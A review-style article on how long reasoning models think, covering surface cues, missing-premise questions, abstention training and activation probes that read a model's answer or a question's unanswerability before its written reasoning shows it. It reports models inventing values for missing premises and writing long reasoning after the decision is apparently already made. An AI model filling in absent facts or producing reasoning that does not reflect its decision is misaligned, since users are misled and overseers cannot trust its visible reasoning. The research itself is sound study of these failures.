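The original model thought three times as long about the mathematics as about the general questions. After retraining, it thought five times as long about the general questions as about the mathematics, although the problems were the same and its accuracy had barely changed. But the benchmark counts only tokens that a model marks as thinking, so it would miss any calculation that the retrained model moved into the visible answer.

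Among the general questions, models thought longer about subjects such as engineering and economics than about history. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models cannot adjust their thinking to the subject, because a subject's average thinking length did not correlate significantly with accuracy or with the benefit of thinking. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The correlation with accuracy was −0.46, so subjects with longer thinking tended to have lower accuracy, as they would if length followed difficulty. The p-value of 0.1 implies that the calculation included only about 14 subjects or groups of subjects, and a sample that small can easily miss a real correlation of moderate size.

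Models also thought substantially longer about questions with numeric answers than about multiple-choice or open-ended questions, which drew similar amounts of thinking. This was so even though most of the numeric questions were factual. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that heavy training on mathematics leads models to treat numbers as a sign that computation is needed.

This comparison is better controlled than the one between mathematics and general questions, because Llama had answered every question of every type correctly in all eight attempts. But the questions still differ in content. Converting metres to centimetres, for example, takes a small calculation. Across five Qwen3 models, thinking raised accuracy by an average of 2.1 percentage points on numeric questions and by 0.3 to 1.2 points on the other types. The numeric gain was not statistically significant for four of the five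 models, but it is consistent with numeric questions needing a little more work.

A model may also reason longer about a numeric answer because it checks the number by a second method, even if it hasn't misjudged the difficulty. Asked how many time zones Russia has, one model recalled the correct answer, 11, almost at once. It then listed the zones from memory, counting seven at first and nine after adding more. It considered whether Russia had abolished some of them, and ended with a wrong answer. Its reasoning was long because the count disagreed with the answer it had recalled. One could isolate the effect of the format by asking for the same fact in digits ("11") and in words ("eleven") and comparing how long the reasoning runs.

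### Irrelevant answer options

Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant answer options to multiple-choice questions, keeping the questions themselves the same and varying the total number of options from 4 to 12. Averaged over five Qwen3 models, thinking length rose by 42 tokens per added option, and a straight line fitted the averages with an R² of 0.94.

Going from 4 options to 12 would therefore add about 336 tokens, a large increase for models that averaged roughly 750 to 950 tokens on the general questions. The R² describes the averages at each number of options, so it shows that these averages lie close to a line, not that the number of options accounts for 94% of the variation between individual responses.

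The added options did cause the extra thinking. Whether they also gave the model more work to do depends on how it solves the question. If it recalls the answer and finds it in the list, extra options add almost no work, because a model reads the whole prompt before it writes its first token. But a model that considers every option has to reject each wrong one, so each added option increases the work by a similar amount.

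The second procedure would produce this straight line. Forty-two tokens is about 30 English words, enough to name an option and say why it is wrong. If the models used the tokens that way, their procedure was inefficient, but they were not treating a long list of options as a sign of a hard question.

Reading the model's reasoning could settle this. Tokens spent on the added options would suggest elimination, while more rechecking of the correct answer would suggest that the longer list acts as a cue. One could also move the irrelevant phrases from the list to a passage the model is told to ignore. They would no longer be candidate answers, so any remaining effect on reasoning length could not come from ruling them out.

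### Instructions to think more or less

Aggarwal and colleagues also added short instructions to the end of each prompt, for both the easy questions and a hard set. The hard set contains puzzles and competition mathematics on which a small reasoning model had outperformed a much larger non-reasoning model. The table shows averages over three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Token counts for the hard set include the final answer, which is usually short.

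| Instruction | Easy: tokens | Easy: accuracy | Hard: tokens | Hard: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,493 | 96.7% | 13,207 | 43.1% |
| Think step by step | 1,638 | 96.4% | 13,580 | 43.2% |
| Don't overthink | 1,147 | 96.7% | 12,424 | 42.0% |
| Give only the answer | 1,111 | 96.6% | 12,401 | 43.2% |

The questions are identical down each column, so the instructions caused the differences. Telling the models not to overthink shortened the average easy response by 346 tokens (23%) and the average hard one by 783 (6%). The effect was larger on hard questions in tokens but much larger on easy questions in proportion, so a single number would not describe it. A two-by-two comparison of cue and difficulty can reveal this.

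The gap between the columns is far larger than any gap between the rows. With no added instruction, responses to the hard set used 11,714 more tokens per question than responses to the easy set. Difficulty probably accounts for much of that difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because mazes and competition problems also look very different from general-knowledge questions.

These instructions change the request but not the problem, so they are good evidence that wording can change thinking length but weak evidence that it misleads a model about difficulty. A model that writes less after being told not to overthink may just be following the instruction. The models also complied only partly. When told to "Give only the answer", they cut their thinking on the easy questions by about a quarter but still averaged more than 1,100 tokens. In Srivastava and colleagues' arithmetic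 tests, a similar request cut Phi-4-reasoning's responses by more than half.

In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) put token budgets in the prompts for AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek-R1 frequently exceeded them, often by a wide margin, without a proportional gain in accuracy.

### Short sentences that are hard to read

Most of these comparisons change how a question looks and try to keep its difficulty the same. Marjanović and colleagues also tested nearly the reverse, using short, plain sentences that people find hard to process. Some were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader towards a wrong grammatical analysis. A well-known example is "The horse raced past the barn fell", where "raced" means "that was raced". Others were comparative illusions, such as "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds acceptable but has no coherent meaning.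 The control sentences were not misleading in these ways.

R1 reasoned for longer about the sentences that people find harder. Mathematical notation cannot explain this, and prompt length probably does not, because the sentences are so short. The result therefore supports a link between thinking length and human difficulty that does not depend on the most obvious surface cues. However, recognition could also explain the result, because linguists have written a great deal about these constructions, and a model trained on their discussions may produce more reasoning about a famous type of sentence.

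R1 also reasoned excessively about the control sentences, repeating itself in loops. As with the trivial sums, thinking length can rise with difficulty even when it is already far too long for easy inputs.

Translating a prompt also changes its form, but should leave the work it requires roughly unchanged. On moral and cultural questions, R1 reasoned significantly longer in English than in Chinese. Token counts are hard to compare across languages, however, because the same thought may take more tokens in one than in another. R1 also gave different answers and expressed different values in the two languages, so it may have weighed different considerations rather than reasoned at greater length about the same ones.

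False or distracting information in a prompt can also lengthen the reasoning. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 usually detected when the supplied text contradicted what it had learned in training, and then used tokens considering what the user might have intended. A solver given a false statement has to decide whether to accept it, so such a passage is not purely a surface cue.

### Notation that is part of the task

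Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, grouped reasoning lengths by the notation of the source text. The task was to translate definitions and theorems from a logic textbook into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They tagged each passage for features such as ellipses, numbered clauses, informal notation and references to figures. The lengths come from 694 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and they estimated token counts by dividing the number of characters by four.

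In the groups compared, the median failed attempt was four to six times as long as the median successful one. The groups also failed at different rates, so it is hard to attribute a difference in length between them to notation. Passages with informal notation had a pass rate 15.9 percentage points lower than the rest, and passages that referred to a figure had one 16.1 points lower.

Different failure rates alone could make average reasoning length differ between notations. Suppose every successful attempt takes 1,000 tokens and every failed one takes 5,000, whatever the notation. A group of passages with a 25% pass rate would average 4,000 tokens, and a group in another notation with a 10% pass rate would average 4,600. The second group's notation would seem to lengthen reasoning by 15%, although the whole difference comes from how often attempts fail.

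Notation is also part of the true difficulty of this task rather than a surface cue. A textbook can write "a₁, …, aₙ" and rely on the reader to understand the dots, but a Lean definition has to spell out what they stand for. Longer reasoning about notation therefore wouldn't indicate that a model had misjudged the difficulty.

Feng and colleagues ran a controlled test of padding, but they measured accuracy rather than reasoning length. They added related but unnecessary definitions to the material supplied with each passage, which raised the average input from 359 lines of code to 1,383. The pass rate of Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning fell from 17.6% to 16.2%. The padding may have changed the task as well as the input's length, because the model had to find the definitions it needed among a larger number of unnecessary ones.

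### The same problem in another form

Changing a problem's subject while keeping its solution the same would be a more direct test than comparing engineering questions with history questions. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *ISOSCI*, built 144 pairs of science problems for this kind of comparison, but they measured accuracy, not thinking length. In one pair, one problem asks for the pressure of a gas and the other for the pH of a weak acid. Both require recalling a formula, substituting the given values and calculating, but the gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem needs a square root and a logarithm. If a model thought longer about the acid problem, either the extra arithmetic or the change of subject could explain it.

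Comparisons of words with symbols are similarly hard to interpret. "Solve 2x + 3 = 11" and "Doubling a number and adding 3 gives 11; what is the number?" both take one subtraction and one division, but a solver may first turn the verbal version into an equation, which is a small extra step. If a model thinks longer about the verbal version, the cause could be either the wording or that step. Longer thinking about the symbolic version would be stronger evidence that notation matters, because that version is already an equation.

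Labels such as "easy" and "olympiad" avoid this problem because they leave the text of the question unchanged. An experimenter could attach each label to both easy and hard questions, so that it is false half the time. If a model thought longer about an easy sum when it was labelled "olympiad", the label would have caused the difference, even though it is not an instruction about length like "don't overthink". The label would still carry information, though, since a person told that a simple-looking sum came from an olympiad would have good reason to look for a catch.

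## Questions with a missing premise

In one GSM8K problem, Kyle buys last year's best-selling book for $19.50 with a 25% discount, and the solver has to find the original price, which is $26. Removing the sentence that gives the discount makes the problem unsolvable, and the right response is then a line or two asking for the discount.

A missing-premise question lacks a fact needed for a unique answer. Deleting the fact barely changes how the question looks. Kyle's question is slightly shorter without it but still has a price and a request for a number. If thinking length followed surface cues, a reasoning model should write about as much for the altered version as for the intact one. If it followed the work required, the model should write less, because noticing the gap in a simple problem takes no more work than solving it. On questions like this one, DeepSeek-R1 wrote more than two and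 a half times as much for the altered versions as for the intact ones.

### Definition and construction

The definition comes from Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*. Let P be a set of premises, Q a question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers to Q that follow logically from P. Take away one premise and call the remaining set P′. The result is a missing-premise problem if

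|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1

where the bars count the answers in the set. Read strictly, the second count has to be zero, because anything that follows from fewer premises also follows from all of them. Many original prices are compatible with Kyle's $19.50, but none of them follows from it.

Fan and colleagues built four sets of questions. They deleted one numerical condition at random from each of 582 GSM8K problems, and people then checked that the problem had become unsolvable. They chose the deletions by hand for 58 competition problems from MATH500. Each question in these two sets has an intact original for comparison.

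The other two sets have no originals and fit the definition only loosely. One has 300 questions, each combining the story from one elementary word problem with the question from another. In one, a story about Paco's cookies is followed by the question of how many pencils "she" has. The other set has 50 formulas with at least one undefined variable, such as ln(a + b). The simplest question of this kind is "What is the value of a?" R1 answered 2 after several minutes and thousands of tokens.

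### Longer responses, with and without abstention

The table shows results on the GSM8K questions for five reasoning models, followed by four ordinary ones. A model abstains if it points out that information is missing and either declines to answer or asks for the missing information. Token counts cover the whole response.

| | Intact: tokens | Altered: tokens | Altered: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
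| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |
| o1-mini | 449 | 762 | 40.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 148 | 131 | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |

Every reasoning model wrote more when a premise was missing, and every ordinary model wrote slightly less. Most of the reasoning models also abstained less often, but o1 abstained more often than any other model in the table. It still wrote 2.4 times as much as it did on the intact questions, so long responses and failure to abstain are separate problems.

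Fan and colleagues ran the open models with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token and can get a reasoning model stuck repeating itself. That may have inflated R1's total, but OpenAI's models ran on their default settings and show the gap too. For the formulas, GPT-4o acted as judge and counted an answer containing variables as a failure to abstain. "It equals ln(a + b), whatever a and b are" is a sensible reply to the question about ln(a + b), so R1's abstention rate of 6% on the formulas is probably too low.

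### Doubt in the second paragraph

R1 usually expressed doubt early that the altered GSM8K questions could be answered as written. Fan and colleagues split each response into paragraphs and had GPT-4o judge whether each paragraph expressed such doubt. R1 did so in 95.5% of its responses, on average at about the second paragraph of 54. At most about one in six of these doubting responses ended in abstention, assuming that every response that abstained had also expressed doubt.

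R1's response about Kyle's book shows what can fill the other 52 paragraphs. R1 noted in the second paragraph that the question gives no discount. It then considered whether the price included sales tax, whether the question was a trick, and whether an earlier question in a series had stated the discount. It finally assumed a 25% discount and answered $26. Both figures match the original GSM8K problem. R1 may have remembered that problem from its training data, or it may have picked a common discount.

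Word counts show the same pattern across the whole set. R1 used "alternatively" an average of 1.7 times per response to intact questions and 16.9 times per response to altered ones. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" rose from about 4 to 45, while "check" rose only from 2.5 to 3.8, proportionally less than the text grew. R1 therefore seems to use most of the extra text to try out new interpretations, not for the rechecking seen on trivial sums.

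A paragraph of doubt is a weak sign of recognition, since a careful solver might wonder about a missing condition and then find it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, set a stricter standard. Their judge, whose verdicts agreed with human annotators about 96% of the time, read the whole response and decided whether the model had detected the missing information. They then computed

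abstention at detection = (responses that detect and abstain) / (responses that detect)

They tested two reasoning models on Fan and colleagues' questions and on four parts of AbstentionBench, a collection of unanswerable questions. The questions covered history, mathematics, graduate-level science and medical diagnosis. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. Qwen3-30B-Thinking detected it in 52.9% and abstained in 21.1%. Both models therefore abstained in about 40% of the cases where they detected that information was missing.

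By this count, the models most often never recognised the missing premise, in 55% of cases for the first model and 47% for the second. They recognised it but answered anyway in 27% and 32% of cases. Fan and colleagues found a much higher rate of suspicion, possibly because they used a looser standard, easier questions or a larger model. Their conclusion that models recognise a question is unsolvable but fail to say so fits R1 on grade-school problems better than reasoning models in general.

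### How training creates the habit

Fan and colleagues showed that a model can learn this behaviour from very few examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, on 50 of R1's responses to the formulas, then tested it on GSM8K. Fine-tuning made its responses longer on both intact and altered questions and created a length gap between the two. The model also abstained less.

The training questions were bare formulas and the test questions were stories, so the model learned more than how to react to one kind of prompt. But the 50 responses were probably almost all long searches that ended in an answer, because R1 rarely abstained on formulas by the judge's standard. The experiment also needs a control, because training on 50 R1 responses to solvable problems might have lengthened the model's responses just as much.

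Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar effect on abstention. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored responses to 274 human-verified questions with a missing premise. Asking for the missing fact earned the most credit, followed by giving a formula with the unknown left in, simply abstaining, and making up a value. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to solvable problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7, while raising its accuracy on GSM8K from 83.7% to 93.9%.

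When about 30% of the training problems lacked a premise and the reward followed the test's scoring scale, the same model scored 51.7, and 91.5% on GSM8K. That gain partly reflects training on the test's criteria. Such training can't explain the fall to 8.7, which is good evidence that rewarding only answers teaches a model to answer even when a premise is missing. Tong and colleagues measured the kind of response but not its length.

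### Training models to stop

Gu and colleagues trained their two models on Fan and colleagues' questions, both altered and intact. Under the basic reward, a model earned 1 point for abstaining on an altered question or for answering an intact one correctly. It lost 1 point for abstaining on an intact question and got 0 for any other outcome.

They also developed a method called Judge-Then-Solve, which makes the model begin by briefly checking the given information and judging the question "answerable" or "unanswerable". If it judges the question unanswerable, it must stop thinking at once and abstain. The model first learned the format from 1,091 worked examples. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for following the format, acting on its verdict and getting the outcome right, with a small length term that applied only to failures.

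A third approach needed no training, only a prompt instructing the model to check first that it had all the necessary information, to say so if any was missing, and otherwise to answer in as few tokens as possible.

| | R1-Distill-14B: abstained | Unanswerable: tokens | Answerable: tokens | Qwen3-30B: abstained | Unanswerable: tokens | Answerable: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.6% | 2,606 | 1,687 | 21.1% | 2,839 | 2,659 |
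| Prompt only | 52.7% | 715 | 1,047 | 65.8% | 960 | 1,440 |
| Basic reward | 52.7% | 1,765 | 1,770 | 63.6% | 1,200 | 1,694 |
| Judge-Then-Solve | 88.5% | 349 | 845 | 72.4% | 343 | 810 |

Judge-Then-Solve raised the rate at which both models abstained after detecting that a question was unanswerable to above 99%. The format nearly guarantees this, since a model that has written "unanswerable" is not allowed to go on. Detection, which the format does not guarantee, rose from 45.3% to 88.7% for the first model and from 52.9% to 72.9% for the second. Accuracy on answerable questions dropped from 91.8% to 86.8% and from 97.5% to 93.4%, partly because the models now refused some of them.

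The basic reward lowered accuracy by less than two points and also changed how the models worked on hard problems that do have answers. Gu and colleagues tested the models on 450 olympiad math problems from Omni-Math and used a language model to count moments of unproductive hesitation, such as returning to a settled point without a new idea. These fell by 40.0% for Qwen3 and 27.8% for the R1 distillation. Qwen3's average response shrank from 44,000 tokens to 34,800, while the R1 distillation's shrank only from 25,300 to 24,400.

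The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for Qwen3 and from 76.7% to 77.8% for the distilled model. Those gains are two and five problems out of 450, too few to count as an improvement, and Gu and colleagues trained each model only once. Still, the result suggests that much of the hesitation was not helping. It is less clear why the hesitation fell. The basic reward is described in the paper's main text as ignoring length, but an appendix mentions a small length adjustment, which could have shortened the responses directly.

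### Retests in 2026

The gap between altered and intact questions is smaller in recent measurements, and is only 7% for Qwen3-30B in the table above. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their non-reasoning counterparts, using grade-school problems with one variable removed and questions from AbstentionBench. They told every model that information might be missing and to stop immediately if it was.

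The reasoning models' working was at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. The evidence that it was longer is suggestive but weak, with an estimated probability of 85%. The four models that were later retrained averaged 1,261 tokens on unanswerable questions and 1,055 on answerable ones. A language-model judge found the first mention of missing information within roughly the first quarter of the working. Ordinary models showed no clear difference in length, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

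Tsvilodub and colleagues also timed 83 people on 24 of the questions. Overall, people took about as long to recognise and explain a gap as to solve a complete problem, but hard solvable mathematics problems took them about 39% longer than unanswerable ones. Participants had seen an example of each kind beforehand and had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before typing anything, so abstaining was an obvious option.

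Newer studies disagree about whether thinking helps or hinders models in recognising missing premises. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused Fan and colleagues' altered GSM8K and MATH questions and let models reply that a question was underspecified. With thinking switched on, Qwen3-8B's score for identifying such questions fell from 73.1 to 47.4, and Qwen3-32B's from 76.8 to 62.8. The score also penalises a model for calling an answerable olympiad problem underspecified when it fails to solve it, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the models missed more of the missing premises.

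*TRIAGE* (2026), by contrast, suggests that extended reasoning helps when models must decide which questions are worth attempting. Models had to plan how to divide a token budget among questions before working on them, and leaving an unanswerable question out of the plan counted as detecting it. Across ten models tested with and without extended reasoning, average detection was 0.47 with it and 0.26 without.

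The largest model Tsvilodub and colleagues tested has 32 billion parameters, so their measurements don't show how much the largest models of late 2026 write when a premise is missing.

### The look of a problem, or the lack of an answer

One explanation for the long responses is that anything resembling a mathematics problem sets off a long attempt to solve it. Gu and colleagues asked the original Qwen3 model for the probability that three points all lie within one radius of each other, without saying how the points were chosen or whether they lie on the circle. The model assumed the usual contest set-up and began calculating, with little uncertainty about its next tokens. It seems to have filled in the missing premises from its familiarity with such problems.

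A question with a missing premise resembles a solvable one, which may be why a model starts solving it and sometimes never notices the gap. But that resemblance cannot explain why R1 wrote 2,000 more tokens when a premise was missing, because the altered question looks almost the same as the intact one and is shorter. A model that silently fills in the premise should write about as much as it would for the complete problem.

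The extra text makes more sense if the model keeps thinking because it hasn't reached an answer. When a premise is missing, each attempt stalls before it produces a result to check, so the model tries another interpretation of the question. R1's many alternatives and few checks fit this account. The extra text on "What is the value of a?" fits too, since that question has hardly any of the features that accompany difficulty.

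Gu and colleagues' prompt provides better evidence because it gave the models another way to finish without changing the questions. Before the prompt, both models wrote more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. With it, they wrote about a third less on the unanswerable ones, even though the request to use few tokens applied only to the answerable ones. Since the questions looked the same as before, their surface cues cannot explain the reversal.

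Yet letting models abstain does not always keep their reasoning short. Tsvilodub and colleagues' prompt also allowed abstention, and their models still wrote somewhat more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. When they trained four models with a reward only for correct answers and correct abstentions, the models abstained considerably more often, but their reasoning on unanswerable questions shrank only from 1,261 tokens to 1,170. R1 similarly abstained on 84.3% of the mismatched stories, yet averaged 1,996 tokens on them, far more than it needed for the intact GSM8K problems.

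In these cases the model did arrive at a conclusion, namely that the question had no answer, and kept going. The habit of checking that lengthens the working on trivial sums would explain this if models also recheck a decision to abstain. Tsvilodub and colleagues' own reward attacks that habit directly:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 · correct − 0.5 · (n − k)/n

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer or a right abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the working, and k is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. If no sentence does, the last term is zero. A model that first mentions missing information in sentence 10, writes 30 more sentences and then rightly abstains scores 0.625. If it abstains at sentence 10 instead, it scores 1.

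After this training, reasoning averaged 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and 689 on answerable ones, a 44% reduction averaged over the two kinds. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about three points. A model could also have earned a higher reward by mentioning the missing premise later, but the three smaller models still first mentioned it at about the same place. Most of the text after that point was therefore unnecessary for deciding to abstain.

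These long responses count against the idea that length follows difficulty if difficulty means the work required, but not if it means how often the model fails. Spotting the gap in an altered GSM8K problem takes little work, and people do it in about the time they need for a solvable problem. But R1 failed to abstain on 83.5% of those questions, so their model difficulty was high. Its thinking got longer as its failure rate rose, even though the work required fell.

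### When the gap is hard to find

The altered competition problems are a less clear case, because recognising the gap can take nearly as much work as solving the original. In one of them, a school has 360 students, of whom 15 take calculus, physics and chemistry and 15 take none of the three. There are 180 in calculus, 75 in both calculus and chemistry, 75 in both physics and chemistry, and 30 in both physics and calculus. Twice as many students take chemistry as physics. The question is how many take physics.

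Writing p for physics and c for chemistry, and counting the 345 students who take at least one subject, gives

345 = 180 + c + p − 75 − 75 − 30 + 15

so c + p = 330. Since c = 2p, the answer is 110. Now suppose the sentence about twice as many students is missing. The solver still has to set up the equation to discover that it has two unknowns, and that p could be any whole number from 90 to 195. The remaining numbers give no hint of this at first sight.

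On this set, R1 averaged 7,268 tokens for the altered problems and 3,200 for the intact ones, and abstained only 3.8% of the time. Ordinary models struggled too. GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 46.9% on the GSM8K questions to 15.4% on this set, and Gemma's fell from 53.8% to 38.5%. Some of R1's long reasoning was therefore necessary, but finding the gap in a problem like the one above takes no more work than solving it, so the search for the gap cannot explain why R1 used more than twice as many tokens on the altered problems.

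Finding the gap can be harder in research-level problems. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 99 flawed problems, with contradictions, missing assumptions or no unique answer, and models got credit only for identifying the flaw. The best of eleven models, GLM-5, did so in 49.5% of attempts, compared with 43.1% for GPT-5, 26.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.7% for the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. The problems had been submitted to a mathematics benchmark but failed quality control. Even the people who wrote them had missed the flaws, so a model would have good reason to think about one for a long time.

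## What activations show while the model keeps thinking

A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens about an easy or unanswerable question may have misjudged the question, or it may have judged it correctly and failed to stop. Fan and colleagues found that R1 usually expressed doubt about a missing premise long before it finished, which suggests a failure to stop in that case. But the text a model writes may not reflect what determines how long it thinks.

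Probes are a second source of evidence. If a probe can detect early in the reasoning that a question has no answer, or predict which answer the model will give, the model's activations already contained useful information and it kept writing anyway. If the probe succeeds only near the end, the earlier text may have been necessary.

### Probing for answerability

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested five reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on altered competition problems from a collection called SUM. Its creators made each problem unanswerable by deleting a key fact, making one ambiguous, setting an unrealistic condition, adding an unrelated object or removing the question. The researchers prompted the models to add no assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

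The probe was linear and read the output of one layer's attention step at single tokens of the working. Liu and colleagues trained one probe per layer on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable problems, using 1,000 random tokens from each response, and kept the best layer. To judge a partial response, they averaged the probe's output over the tokens so far:

P(unanswerable) = (1/t) Σᵢ σ(θ·xᵢ)

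Here xᵢ is the activation vector at the i-th token, θ contains the probe's weights, σ is the logistic function and t is the number of tokens. Accuracy rose steadily over the course of the reasoning and ended above 80% for most models. Part of that rise may come from averaging, since the mean of many noisy readings is steadier than the mean of a few.

This accuracy covers both answerable and unanswerable problems, so it isn't directly comparable with an abstention rate, which covers only unanswerable ones. The probe's F1 score allows a fairer comparison. F1 combines recall, the share of unanswerable problems that the probe flags, with precision, the share of flagged problems that are unanswerable. For a given F1, recall is lowest when precision is perfect, where it equals F1/(2 − F1). The last column below gives this minimum recall for the published scores on complete responses.

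| | Abstained | Made up an answer | Hit the 10,000-token limit | Probe's recall, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 27.8% | 55.3% | 69% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 25.0% | 53.9% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 25.0% | 38.0% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 16.6% | 36.3% | 75% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 17.9% | 27.8% | 78% |

For the Llama model, the probe caught at least four times as many unanswerable problems as the model declined to answer. (The paper's token averages do not fit these shares. If 55.3% of the Llama model's responses reached 10,000 tokens, its average would be at least 5,530, but the reported figure is 5,088.)

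The gap does not show that the models had hidden knowledge. The probe used activations from the written reasoning, where a model often says that the problem may lack information, so it may have detected doubts the model had already written down. A text baseline given the same reasoning would show how much the activations add.

The probes may also have learned to recognise edited problems. A problem with its question removed looks odd whether or not a model has understood that it has no answer. The same probes did about as well or better on UMWP, a separate collection of elementary word problems, with AUROCs from 0.87 to 0.97. A quirk of SUM's editing therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but unsolvable problems from different collections could still share wording that the probes detect. A stricter test would include problems edited in similar ways but still solvable, for example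 with a redundant fact deleted.

### Stopping the model when the probe fires

Liu and colleagues next made the model answer as soon as the probe classified a problem as unanswerable. The answer was "I don't know" only 24.5% of the time for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 48.3% for Qwen3-8B. When they inserted a warning that information might be missing and that assumptions were forbidden, the rates were 80.6% and 74.9%.

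Failing to stop was not R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's only fault. Ending its reasoning early without the warning raised abstention from 21.1% to 43.5%, but also raised the share of made-up answers from 25.0% to 35.2%. Information that a probe could read had too little effect on the model's answer, as well as on the length of its reasoning. With both the early exit and the warning, the model abstained on 73.9% of unanswerable problems, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by about two points.

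In a further test, Liu and colleagues interrupted failed responses at many points and asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable. The models often gave the right reason, but this result is weaker than it looks because the prompt had already stated that the problem was unanswerable.

Steering provides some evidence that an answerability signal can affect behaviour. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) found a direction in activation space that makes models abstain when they are steered along it. The procedure chose that direction partly for its steering effect, so the result shows that such a direction exists but doesn't show that models normally rely on it.

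### Reading the final answer from partial working

For answerable questions, a probe can be used to detect the answer itself. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps. The probe's target was the option the model would eventually choose, right or wrong.

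An ordinary linear probe on a single token failed, with 31.9% accuracy where guessing gives 25%. The answer is evidently not readable at every position. Boppana and colleagues therefore used an attention probe, which learns which tokens to read. In its simplest form it gives each token so far a weight

aᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·hⱼ)

where hᵢ is the activation vector at token i and q is learned in training. It then adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights and applies a linear function to the sum to score the four options. Averaged over all positions in R1's working on MMLU-Redux, this probe was right 88.0% of the time. An identical probe trained on random labels scored 28.2%.

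They compared the probe with two other ways of predicting the answer. One forced the model to answer immediately. The other gave the partial working to a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it which option, if any, the text pointed to.

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were far above chance from the start of the reasoning, and the text reader reached similar accuracy later. For example, on a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in R1's eventual answer was above 90% from the first step, but R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout.

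On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compare the two tests using the difference between the probe's rate of improvement and the text reader's. For R1, this difference was 0.417 on the easier test and 0.012 on the harder one. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller gap between the tests.

The text reader's lag makes the written reasoning seem less revealing than it was, because the reader was told not to solve the question and to give no prediction when in doubt. The forced answers support the same contrast between the tests without relying on that reader or a trained probe.

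The tests also differ in subject matter and style, so difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Comparing models on the same questions keeps the wording fixed. On MMLU-Redux, average probe accuracy rose from 55% for the smallest model distilled from R1 to 73% for the largest and 88% for R1 itself. The answer was readable earlier in models that presumably found the questions easier.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, got mixed results with similar probes on smaller models. A probe limited to 64 tokens at a time scored 29.4% a quarter of the way through R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning, against 26.7% for always choosing the most common letter. A probe that covered all the reasoning so far could clearly read Qwen3-8B's final answer even before the text had mentioned any option. When Qwen3-8B answered wrongly, this probe gave the model's answer 79.8%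 of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so the probe was not solving the questions itself.

### Tokens saved by stopping early

If a probe can read the answer early, a system can stop the model's reasoning once the probe is confident enough and use the probe's prediction. The table shows results for a 95% confidence threshold, taken from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of the researchers work. The last column gives accuracy as a share of the model's accuracy with its full reasoning.

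| | Test | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA-Diamond | 26.1% | 98.2% |

The paper's abstract mentions savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux, but the 68% figure is the one with a stated threshold and accuracy. The apparent gain for R1 on GPQA-Diamond is about one question out of 157.

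Researchers found similar results when they forced a smaller model to answer partway through its reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3-4B answer after each sentence of its reasoning, on tasks that included multiple-choice questions, mathematics and choosing a software tool. The answer changed in only 32% of cases, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change.

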